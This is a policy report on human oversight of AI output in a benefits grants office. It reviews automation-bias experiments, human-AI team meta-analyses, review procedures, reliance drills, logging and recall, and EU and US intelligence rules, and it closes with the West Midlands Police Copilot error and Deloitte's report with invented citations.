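*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After their first answer, most received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

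Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge showed the most automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Slight familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than none. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so this pattern mostly reflects experience and familiarity rather than technical understanding.

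In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the comparison group. They did so in 8.5% of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the comparison group made almost no distinction.

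Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. On a question with two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, so members of the public had more reason than the cadets to consider someone else's view.

People may also follow advice that contains no information. Houston Herald reports two target-identification experiments in which the AI's advice was random. When the advice contradicted their decisions, participants reversed them 58.3% of the time in one experiment and 67.3% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

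There is less evidence on working intelligence analysts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, but it does not test this. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments, run for the National Intelligence University, that imitated parts of analysts' work. In one, members of the public used AI recommendations to decide which films to produce. Those who considered themselves non-experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, for example from words to percentages. The task had no objectively right answers, so the result shows that the AI had more influence, not that people made more errors. It is still a reason for the grants office to be careful when it redesigns the caseworker's page.

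### Whether people improve on the AI

Experiments with planted errors show how people handle bad advice, but an office also needs to know whether adding a person improves results overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

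People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better in that experiment, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The result depended strongly on who was better alone, as two tasks from the same experiment illustrate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

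Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Participants could recognise birds, so they could correct many of the AI's mistakes, but they could hardly recognise fake hotel reviews and had no sound basis for overruling it there. A caseworker with the full claim file is probably better able to judge when to overrule the AI than one with only the summary, whose position is closer to that of participants judging the reviews.

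The same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some errors are likely. Such errors are unlikely to explain the main finding, because the results closely match those of the earlier study, which mostly covered other papers and older kinds of AI.

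The averages show that adding a reviewer can make results worse than the AI's own, if the reviewer overrules it at the wrong times. That doesn't mean the office should let the AI decide alone, because the averages measure performance on tasks researchers chose and leave out reasons for involving a person, such as hearing a claimant's explanation.

### What helps reviewers

People should be less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes if they form their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first.

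*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no overall advantage in judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one. On final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9%.

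The two results are compatible because the AI in this trial scored 87% alone, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, so deferring to it usually helped. An office that wants to catch the AI's errors, rather than raise the average score, has more reason to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Even in this trial, the clinicians who judged first made their diagnoses or next steps worse in 8% of cases after seeing the AI's answer.

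Everett and colleagues also found signs that the AI had copied the clinicians. When the AI was given the clinician's answers before writing its own, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. If the grants office wants a second opinion from its language model, it should not give the model the caseworker's view beforehand.

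**Explanations.** The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone. That link may reflect other differences between the experiments. In *From Text to Trust*, adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions about income and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

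Hood's experiments were more encouraging. Experienced professionals used an AI to help count items in images or documents, and were more accurate when it showed the results of six algorithms instead of only the preferred answer. They were also more accurate when they could choose how much detail to see, whichever level they chose. For the grants office, the most useful explanation is probably a reference to the page that supports each claim, because a caseworker can check it, whereas a fluent argument may only make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

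Confidence displays made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI appeared confident. Overall, though, participants showed the opposite of automation bias: they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

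A warning worked better in a trial with 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the Pakistani trial, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

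The ratings came from three other language models, so they gave the physicians new information about each answer, not just a reminder to be careful. Other models may spot the researchers' planted errors more easily than a language model's natural mistakes, which similar models may share. The benefit in an office could therefore be smaller.

Some designs prompt people to think by making them answer a question or complete a step before they accept the AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several of these designs in AI-assisted writing. Most comparisons showed no significant difference in how often people missed errors.

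Training can improve specific skills. In an experiment with 32 intelligence analysts, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training helped them tell real images from AI-generated ones. But the analysts knew they were looking for fakes, whereas a caseworker has to notice an error while trying to finish a claim.

**Time and accountability.** People are more likely to defer to AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. More time should therefore help a caseworker who can use it to check the original letters, but probably not one who has nothing to compare the summary with. The trials with physicians used written cases and didn't test how people act when they are accountable for a real mistake. Accountability could make a caseworker more careful, or it could make following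 the tool feel safer than overruling it.

### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, examined 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a questionable tool because a person will check it, and then blame that person when the tool goes wrong. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

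At the grants office, for example, an independent review of the AI tools can seem less urgent because caseworkers check the output. If a wrong summary stops an honest claimant's payment, the office can blame the caseworker for not reading the file, even if the caseworker had only ten minutes to read forty pages.

The usual reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which organisations can change. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) studies incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence, and concludes that training, design and processes can reduce automation bias. The Home Office specialists who checked the interview summaries had the original transcripts and the authority to stop a summary. They caught errors, although nobody reported how many they missed.

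This reply answers Green's claim that people cannot oversee AI, but not the rest of his argument. An agency can satisfy a policy that merely requires "human oversight" without giving the reviewer time, information or authority. The disagreement is therefore largely about who has to prove that a review works. Green would have the agency prove it before using the tool, which is the better answer because a claimant can't see how carefully anyone read the file. However, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that people cannot oversee AI. People corrected the AI well in the bird task, and the physicians improved when they received a useful warning.

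### From the laboratory to the office

These effects will probably differ in size for caseworkers. Planted errors appeared in half the cases in the trials with physicians, and 30% of the later mammograms had wrong suggestions. At a 9% error rate, about one in eleven summaries a caseworker sees would be wrong. Errors this rare may be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool could therefore produce fewer errors while its users miss a larger share of them.

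Other differences could make office workers better at catching errors than participants in experiments, who get a few cases and have little at stake. Caseworkers know their rules and forms, can call a claimant, and may learn over months which mistakes the tool tends to make.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world medical trial, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the comparison didn't test how the physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong.

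An organisation can measure how well its own staff catch errors in AI output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes discreetly planting mistakes in the AI's output during normal work and seeing whether people notice. In the grants office, a manager could change a few summaries to say falsely that the claimant missed a deadline, then count how many caseworkers catch the error. Someone must hold those claims until the caseworker has seen the correction, so that the drill does not stop an honest claimant's payment.

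## Organising human review before a decision

The grants office has 2,925 flagged claims a year, each with its own summary. If each summary contains 20 statements and 2% of statements are false, caseworkers receive 58,500 statements a year, of which 1,170 are false. A review that catches 70% of these errors removes 819 and leaves 351. At 15 minutes a summary, the review takes about 731 hours a year, or nearly 20 weeks of one person's time.

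If errors fall at random, about a third of the summaries contain at least one before review, and about one in nine still do after it. Most of these errors are harmless, such as the wrong date for a routine letter. But if five of the 20 statements in a summary bear on whether to suspend the payment, 9.6% of summaries contain at least one error in those five before review. Specialists in the Home Office pilot withdrew a similar share of summaries, 9%.

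Fifteen minutes for 20 statements is 45 seconds each, which is too short to find a letter in a forty-page file and read it. The office can get more from the same time by spending three minutes on each of the five statements that matter. Across the year, those statements contain about 293 errors. If the slower check catches 90% of them, 29 remain, compared with 88 at a catch rate of 70%. Nobody would then check the other 15 statements, so about 878 lesser errors would stay in the files, where a later caseworker may rely on one.

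### Which summaries to review in full

A mistaken suspension can leave a claimant without rent money within days, so someone should review every summary before a caseworker suspends a claim based on it. When a caseworker takes no action, an error can still help a fraudster, but it doesn't cut off anyone's income, so reviewing a random sample of those claims is enough.

Suppose caseworkers want to suspend payment on 700 of the 2,925 flagged claims. The office reviews the summaries for all 700, plus 300 drawn at random from the other 2,225. At 15 minutes each, that takes 250 hours. Doubling the time per summary would bring the total to 500 hours, still less than the 731 needed to review all 2,925 at 15 minutes each.

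Reviewing the sample shows how often the summaries are wrong, but it corrects only the ones sampled. The 1,925 summaries that nobody reviews would contain about 770 errors. The office should therefore decide in advance what result would make it review them all. Someone other than the caseworkers should draw the sample after they have finished, so that nobody knows beforehand which files will be checked.

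### Who reviews, and what they check

The reviewer should not be the caseworker who wants to suspend the payment, because that person has already reached a conclusion. Another caseworker can do it if they know the rules, can open the original file and can stop the suspension without asking permission. The office should not judge reviewers by how many files they close.

A reviewer who received only proposed suspensions would know what their colleague had concluded. The office can hide this by putting the 700 proposed suspensions and the 300 sampled claims in one unlabelled queue. A reviewer can then guess that a file is probably a proposed suspension, but can't be certain.

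For each file, the reviewer takes these steps:

1. Before opening the summary, read the claim form and the latest letters, and note what the decision seems to depend on.
2. Mark the statements in the summary that would support a suspension.
3. Open the original document behind each of them. Confirm that it exists, concerns this claimant and supports the wording.
4. Look in the file for anything important that the summary leaves out, such as a hospital stay.
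5. Delete or reword any inference that the summary presents as a fact.
6. Check who will receive the text, and remove whatever they may not see.

The fourth step matters because the count of 1,170 errors includes only false statements. A reviewer could confirm all 20 statements in a summary and still miss the one fact that explains the late form.

The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) teaches British police staff a shorter version. Before relying on what Microsoft Copilot writes, they should consider its source, sense and impact. That is easy to remember, but an office also has to specify which documents staff should open and how long the check should take.

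### The standards in Directive 203

Checking facts does not show whether a summary reasons fairly from them. American intelligence agencies judge that by Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, whose current version dates from 2015. It asks for analysis that is objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of "tradecraft", or good analytical practice, which a reviewer at the grants office could turn into questions:

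| What the directive asks of an analyst | What the reviewer asks of a summary |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Does it say who reported the claimant, and how they would know? |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Does it say how sure the conclusion is, and why? |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Does it turn two changes of bank account into an attempt at concealment? |
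| Analyse alternatives | Does it consider an innocent explanation? |
| Be relevant and address implications | Does it help the caseworker decide about the payment? |
| Argue clearly and logically | Do the facts support the conclusion? |
| Explain changes in judgement, or consistency | If an earlier summary found no problem, what has changed? |
| Make accurate judgements | When similar claims closed, did the conclusions prove right? |
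| Use visual information where it helps | Would a timeline make the payments easier to follow? |

The directive also defines words for probability. "Likely" means 55–80%, "unlikely" 20–45%, and "very unlikely" 5–20%. Only 15.4% of the scoring model's flags are right, so going by the score alone, an analyst would have to call fraud "very unlikely". If the language model writes that a flagged claimant is "likely" to be committing fraud, the reviewer should ask what else in the file supports that.

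These standards help a reviewer assess an argument. They are less useful for catching a fabricated fact, because a summary can include a fair comparison of alternatives and a clear statement of uncertainty and still cite a letter that doesn't exist. The reviewer therefore needs to check the sources first.

### What the reviewer signs, and how to settle disagreements

A signature under the word "reviewed" shows very little of what the reviewer did. A more useful form lists the statements the reviewer checked, the document they opened for each, what they changed and what they left unchecked. For example, a reviewer might sign that the bank records confirm both account changes, but that nobody could find the reminder letter mentioned in the summary.

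The manager should sign too, to confirm that the reviewer had the full file, enough time and the authority to stop the suspension. Otherwise the form becomes a way to blame the reviewer for conditions the manager set, the danger Ben Green described in human oversight generally.

Two people who disagree about a fact can usually settle it by looking at the same document. If the document is missing, one of them can call the claimant. Another answer from the language model is poor evidence, since the model produced the disputed statement.

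Disagreements about what the facts mean are harder to resolve. A caseworker may see two new bank accounts as a sign of fraud, while the reviewer thinks the claimant has left a violent partner. They should each write down their reasons and pass the claim to a manager whose performance isn't judged on fraud savings. The manager needs to see both views, because a compromise such as "some concerns remain" would hide the disagreement. The manager should decide within perhaps five working days, and payments should continue in the meantime. This will sometimes send a fraudster another payment, but stopping payments during the review would sometimes leave an honest person without income.

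If a reviewer signs 700 files without ever disagreeing, the manager should find out why. The summaries may be very good, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them.

### Measuring the catch rate

The 70% catch rate is an assumption until the office measures it with reliance drills. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. If they find 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%.

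The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 819 real ones, the summaries probably contained 819 ÷ 0.7 = 1,170 real errors, so 351 remain.

The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones. They would find 585 real errors, and the office would estimate that 251 remained when the true number was 585. The office can reduce this problem by planting errors that the tool made in earlier tests. These should include omissions and unfair inferences as well as false dates, and the office should calculate a separate catch rate for each kind. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every file will search more carefully than usual.

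Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors, so that none stays in a file after the drill. Staff should know that drills take place, but not when. They should also know that the office uses the results to improve the review and not to punish individuals, or they will have a reason to warn each other about a drill.

### When a second reviewer helps

If the office finds 351 remaining errors too many, it may want to add a second reviewer. A second person who also catches 70%, and who works without knowing what the first one found, would catch about 246 of the 351 and leave 105. Reading every summary again takes another 731 hours, or about three hours for each extra error. (The first reviewer found one every 54 minutes.)

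The result is much worse if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. A colleague's approval can influence people much as a machine's answer does, and each reviewer may assume that the other did the careful reading. If the second reviewer then finds only 10% of the errors the first one missed, that is 35 errors, each taking 21 hours to find, and 316 remain in a file that both reviewers have signed.

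Even reviewers who work separately tend to miss the same things, so 105 is probably too optimistic. For example, neither reviewer can notice a hospital letter that the post room never scanned.

Separate reviews also let the office estimate the total number of errors without planting any. Suppose each reviewer finds 819 errors and 573 of them appear on both lists. The estimated total is 819 × 819 ÷ 573, or about 1,170. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the two lists overlap more and this estimate comes out too low. The office can't use the method if the second reviewer has read the first one's notes, because the overlap then partly reflects copying.

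Reviewing everything twice is rarely worth the time. The office could have a second reviewer check one summary in ten, chosen at random, which would take about 73 hours a year.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare a decision, and a grants office in the EU might argue that this exemption covers its summaries. However, the exemption does not apply to tools that profile people.

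The main duty in Article 14 falls on whoever develops the system. They must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics, Article 14 also requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation matters for the same reason that a second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict.

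These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Directive 505, the American intelligence agencies' AI policy, makes staff responsible and accountable for any analysis and decisions they base on AI. They must know how each tool should be used and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy prevents this.

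The two texts therefore protect against different failures. Article 14 bars developers from selling a benefits tool that hides its limits from the caseworker, but it doesn't assign responsibility for a wrong suspension. Directive 505 assigns that responsibility but is less specific about what the tool must show the person who holds it. An analyst who has the right to reject a finding but can't see its sources has little basis for rejecting it. The directive partly addresses this by requiring AI tools, where relevant, to let staff follow Directive 203 and a related directive on citing sources.

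Apart from its rules on risk management, Directive 505 doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who looks up a fact with a free public chatbot may therefore fall outside the accountability rule. Directive 203 would still apply to the finished report, because it sets standards for the analysis whatever tools the analyst used.

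Neither text requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so an organisation could comply with both even if its reviewers miss most errors.

### The West Midlands Police case

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police had to assess the risks of a football match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force advised the city's safety advisory group, which is chaired from the city council and advises on safety at events. The best account of what went wrong is *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January 2026 from Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary. Cooke calls his findings preliminary.

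On 1 October an officer held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed a match between Ajax and Maccabi Tel Aviv in Amsterdam the year before. Nobody recorded it. The officer made handwritten notes, turned them into an email and threw the notes away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. On 10 October the force's gold commander, the officer in overall charge, wrote the group a letter containing inaccurate statements about the Amsterdam match.

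The group first decided to exclude away fans on 16 October, after an oral briefing from the police. Cooke found none of the written errors in that briefing, although he thinks the commanders had them in mind when they chose what to recommend. After public criticism, the group's chair asked for a written report, which the group would use to reconsider the question from the beginning. The police delivered it on 24 October.

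Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report. One was a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the error came from a Microsoft Copilot search. The letter traces none of the other seven to AI.

The other seven mostly exaggerated what had happened in Amsterdam. The report said that fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river", but the Dutch police told inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report described serious assaults on taxi drivers, but an official Dutch document recorded one assault on one driver. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The force's records gave a figure of about 2,000, while the Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had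 deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

A reviewer with the six steps above would have had a good chance of catching most of these errors. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the West Ham match within minutes, and the force already had the official Dutch reports. But parts of the material had never gone through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The force also failed to redact sensitive intelligence before giving the report to the group, and someone later leaked the report to the media.

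Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, affected both the recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. This bias also explains why nobody questioned the West Ham match, which fitted what the officers already believed. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the recommendation.

Senior officers didn't know, or didn't acknowledge, that anyone had used AI. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs on 6 January, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had "basically Googled" past matches. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he later admitted the match came from Copilot. He retired that month. The Jewish Chronicle reports that his temporary successor, Scott Green, switched Copilot off across the force until it had guidelines.

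In its final report, published on 4 September 2026, the inspectorate calls for a government review of safety at public events and makes 36 other recommendations, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The inspectorate says chief constables should put robust quality checks around intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. It also says new guidance for safety advisory groups should tell members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

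Whether anyone committed misconduct is still undecided. In an update of 26 August, the police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), said that a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford may have committed gross misconduct, and that it was investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC also says that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. That can be true only of the group's later reconsideration, because the first decision came before the briefing.

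Police forces have since become more cautious about AI. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that forces in England and Wales were told in August to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. In October the IOPC urged police chiefs to review their AI policies so that staff would not accidentally commit misconduct.

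The inspectorate's recommendations would work better if they did not depend on knowing where AI had been used. If the force had verified only the text that AI produced, it would have caught at most one of the eight errors. Checking every statement in any report made with AI could have caught all eight, but only if someone had told the reviewer about the Copilot search. Staff may not realise they have used AI, because it now reaches offices through search engines and browser plug-ins, as a lawyer quoted in Jacques (2026), *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, points out. A force should check the important statements in every report that could lead to a ban, whether or not anyone has declared using AI.

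## Keeping records and correcting errors after release

Some errors will get past the grants office's reviewers, and the office will learn of them only after a caseworker has stopped a payment. It then has to find out where the wrong statement came from and who else received statements with the same fault. Memory is unreliable for this. For example, the chief constable of West Midlands Police told MPs that his force did not use AI, and later had to correct himself.

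### What to log

Suppose a claimant complains in June that the office stopped her payment over a late form, although she had written to say that she was in hospital. To trace what went wrong, the office needs six records for each summary:

| Record | What the office can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The request, including the office's standing instructions, the user and the time | Whether the wording pushed the model to look for problems |
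| The passages the tool retrieved, with each document's number and version | Whether the model ever received the hospital letter |
| The model version and settings | Which other summaries may have the same fault |
| The output, exactly as the model wrote it | Whether the error was there before anyone edited the text |
| The reviewer's changes | Whether a person missed the error or introduced it |
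| The final summary, who opened it and what they decided | Who relied on it |

The office needs the fourth record because running the request again after a complaint may not reproduce the original output. The model's wording is partly random, the vendor may have withdrawn the old version, and the claim file may have grown since. Asking the model why it left out the letter is also unreliable, because it will produce a plausible answer whether or not that answer is true.

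All six records should share a reference number, which the software prints on the summary. If a caseworker copies a sentence from the summary into a letter, the office's copy of the letter should include the number. For the scoring model, the log must also include the claims it did not flag, because a fault that lowers scores affects only claims that nobody opened.

### Protecting the log and deciding how long to keep it

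A log this detailed copies much of what the office is trying to protect. When one of the 20 cleared staff asks for a summary that draws on an investigation, the log also stores the passages from that investigation. A technician who maintains the log could then read them without clearance. Even a log with the passages removed would show that an investigator had asked about a particular claimant.

Each log entry needs the same access restrictions as the most sensitive document in it. The office can store a document's number and cryptographic fingerprint instead of its text, so anyone who wants to read the document has to go through the original store. This works only if the store keeps old versions. The people who build and use the tool should not be able to edit the log, and the office should record who reads it.

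The longer the office keeps the log, the more there is to leak. But the bias in DUO's profile lasted for over ten years, and an agency that deleted its logs after two years could not have found most of the people affected. A sensible compromise is to keep the full text for as long as a claimant can challenge the decision, plus the time needed to settle the challenge. The office can keep a short entry with the reference number, model version, score and decision for as long as it keeps the claim file. This entry is enough to find the people affected, though not to explain each error. Whenever someone reports a serious fault, the office should suspend all deletion until it finishes investigating.

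### Labels and citations

A label such as "AI-assisted" gives a caseworker very little information. A more useful label would be "A language model wrote this summary. A reviewer checked the five statements about the payment against the file, but not the other 15." The caseworker would then know which statements still need checking.

Organisations also have to decide which uses need a label. Australia's Department of Finance told its staff in 2026 to disclose AI use when the content significantly influences decisions, could pass for human work, or has not been checked by an expert. Staff need not disclose routine drafting or summarising that they review and approve, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. The grants office's summaries would fit both the rule and the exemption, since they are routine and reviewed but also influence whether someone gets paid. The office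 should label them, because a review may miss errors and a reader who doesn't know that AI wrote the text has less reason to look for its typical mistakes.

American intelligence agencies must also decide when AI has "substantially influenced" data, because Directive 505 requires a notice in that case but does not define the words. The directive also calls for tools to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Traceability matters more than the directive's suggested watermark, because a watermark on a page is lost when an analyst copies a paragraph into another report.

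On 2 December 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, on citing public and commercial information. It replaced a 2017 document that was not public. Federal News Network reports that the new standard covers AI-generated reporting, classification models and generative AI. Directives 203 and 206 already set standards for analysis and sourcing, but Pangea Research notes that neither covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool.

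The software vendor Babel Street gives an example of such a citation, which names the AI platform and quotes the prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. Readers can see that AI wrote the material and what the analyst asked for. But the same prompt may produce a different report later, so the analyst also has to save the output and record the model version. The model may also have invented the *National Geographic* articles, so an analyst who wants to rely on one should open it and cite it directly.

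The saved material may not last as long as the report. MeriTalk says the standard allows for different retention periods for outside material and for agencies' own products, which they often keep permanently. If an agency deletes the cited material first, a later reader can see what the analyst relied on but can't check it.

### Registry, audits and warnings under Directive 505

If Directive 505 is still in force, it also requires agencies to track each model throughout its life. Every agency must document its models in a central registry that staff across the intelligence agencies can search. Models too secret for this registry may go in separate ones. A registry helps an agency find out who else uses a faulty model, but the agency needs its logs to find which reports the model affected.

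Each agency must also periodically audit its AI, including the hardware, software and data, for performance and compliance with the rules. Its staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive sets no interval and lets each agency audit itself, so the reliability of the audits depends largely on how independent the auditors are.

Agencies must warn the intelligence community's chief AI officer of changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's necessary work or weaken a function assigned to the community. They must report planned changes as early as possible, and at least 30 days ahead, and unexpected changes as soon as practicable. The chief AI officer may then pass the warning to the council of agencies' AI chiefs.

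In the grants office, the 30-day rule would give the fraud team time to test a new version before the IT department switched to it, but it would not help people who had already relied on a faulty version. For those cases, Directive 505 requires agencies to have a process for responding to inaccurate outputs, which includes telling users how to report problems and correcting poor performance. It does not expressly require an agency to recall reports it has already sent out, so an agency could fix the model and leave its old errors in other agencies' files.

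### Recalling a faulty version

Suppose the grants office's vendor releases a new version of the language model that often leaves out claimants' explanations for late forms. The woman with the hospital letter complains after the version has been in use for 30 days. The log shows that the tool retrieved her letter and passed it to the model, so the fault lies in what the model wrote and not in the search. The office should then take five steps:

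1. **Stop use.** The manager switches off the new version as soon as there is good reason to suspect it, without waiting for proof. Caseworkers go back to the old version if the vendor still offers it, and otherwise read the files themselves.
2. **Find the affected products.** At 2,925 summaries a year, the version wrote about 240 in 30 days, and a search of the log for its version number finds them. Caseworkers will have proposed suspensions on about 58 of those claims, which the office should check first.
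3. **Tell those who relied on them.** The caseworkers and any outside body that received a summary need to know which statement was wrong or missing. Claimants need to know what happened to their payment and how to challenge the decision. Where a suspension may have depended on the fault, the office should resume payment while it checks.
4. **Repair.** The office corrects the summaries and reconsiders the decisions. It also has the vendor fix the model, or changes its own instructions if they caused the problem.
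5. **Retest.** The office runs the repaired tool on its hidden test set and on a separate set of claims with explanations for lateness.

Checking 240 summaries at 15 minutes each takes 60 hours. If nobody had logged the version, the office might have to check all 2,925 of the year's summaries, which would take about 731 hours. Knowing the date of the change would help, but a vendor may move its customers to a new version gradually, so summaries from the same week may come from either version.

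The second step also has to cover saved copies of the faulty summaries. If the claim files contain any, the tool may later retrieve one, and the repaired model may repeat the omission in it. The office should remove the faulty summaries from the search index and check the log for later summaries that drew on them.

A fault in the scoring model would affect many more people. The model scores about 4,110 claims in 30 days, and the office would have to score them all again to find those the model had wrongly flagged or missed.

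### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained references to works that do not exist and a made-up quotation attributed to a federal judge.

The department had a chance to notice the errors before publication. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", mostly broken links in the footnotes. The citations to two invented books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real law professor, had no links to test.

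Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, spotted one of those books because he knew its listed author's work but had never heard of the book. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. A journalist's questions reached the department on 22 August.

Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the judge's quotation, which appeared in the body of the report, in a summary of the case. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. Deloitte had announced the extent of the problem before checking the whole document.

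On 2 September Deloitte explained the cause to the Department of Finance. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. But after finishing the review, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten the case summary and to complete and format citations. People reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

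The staff had given the AI their full source list for the citations. A simple program could have checked the finished footnotes against that list and marked every work missing from it. This would have caught any reference the AI added, but not a false one already on the list.

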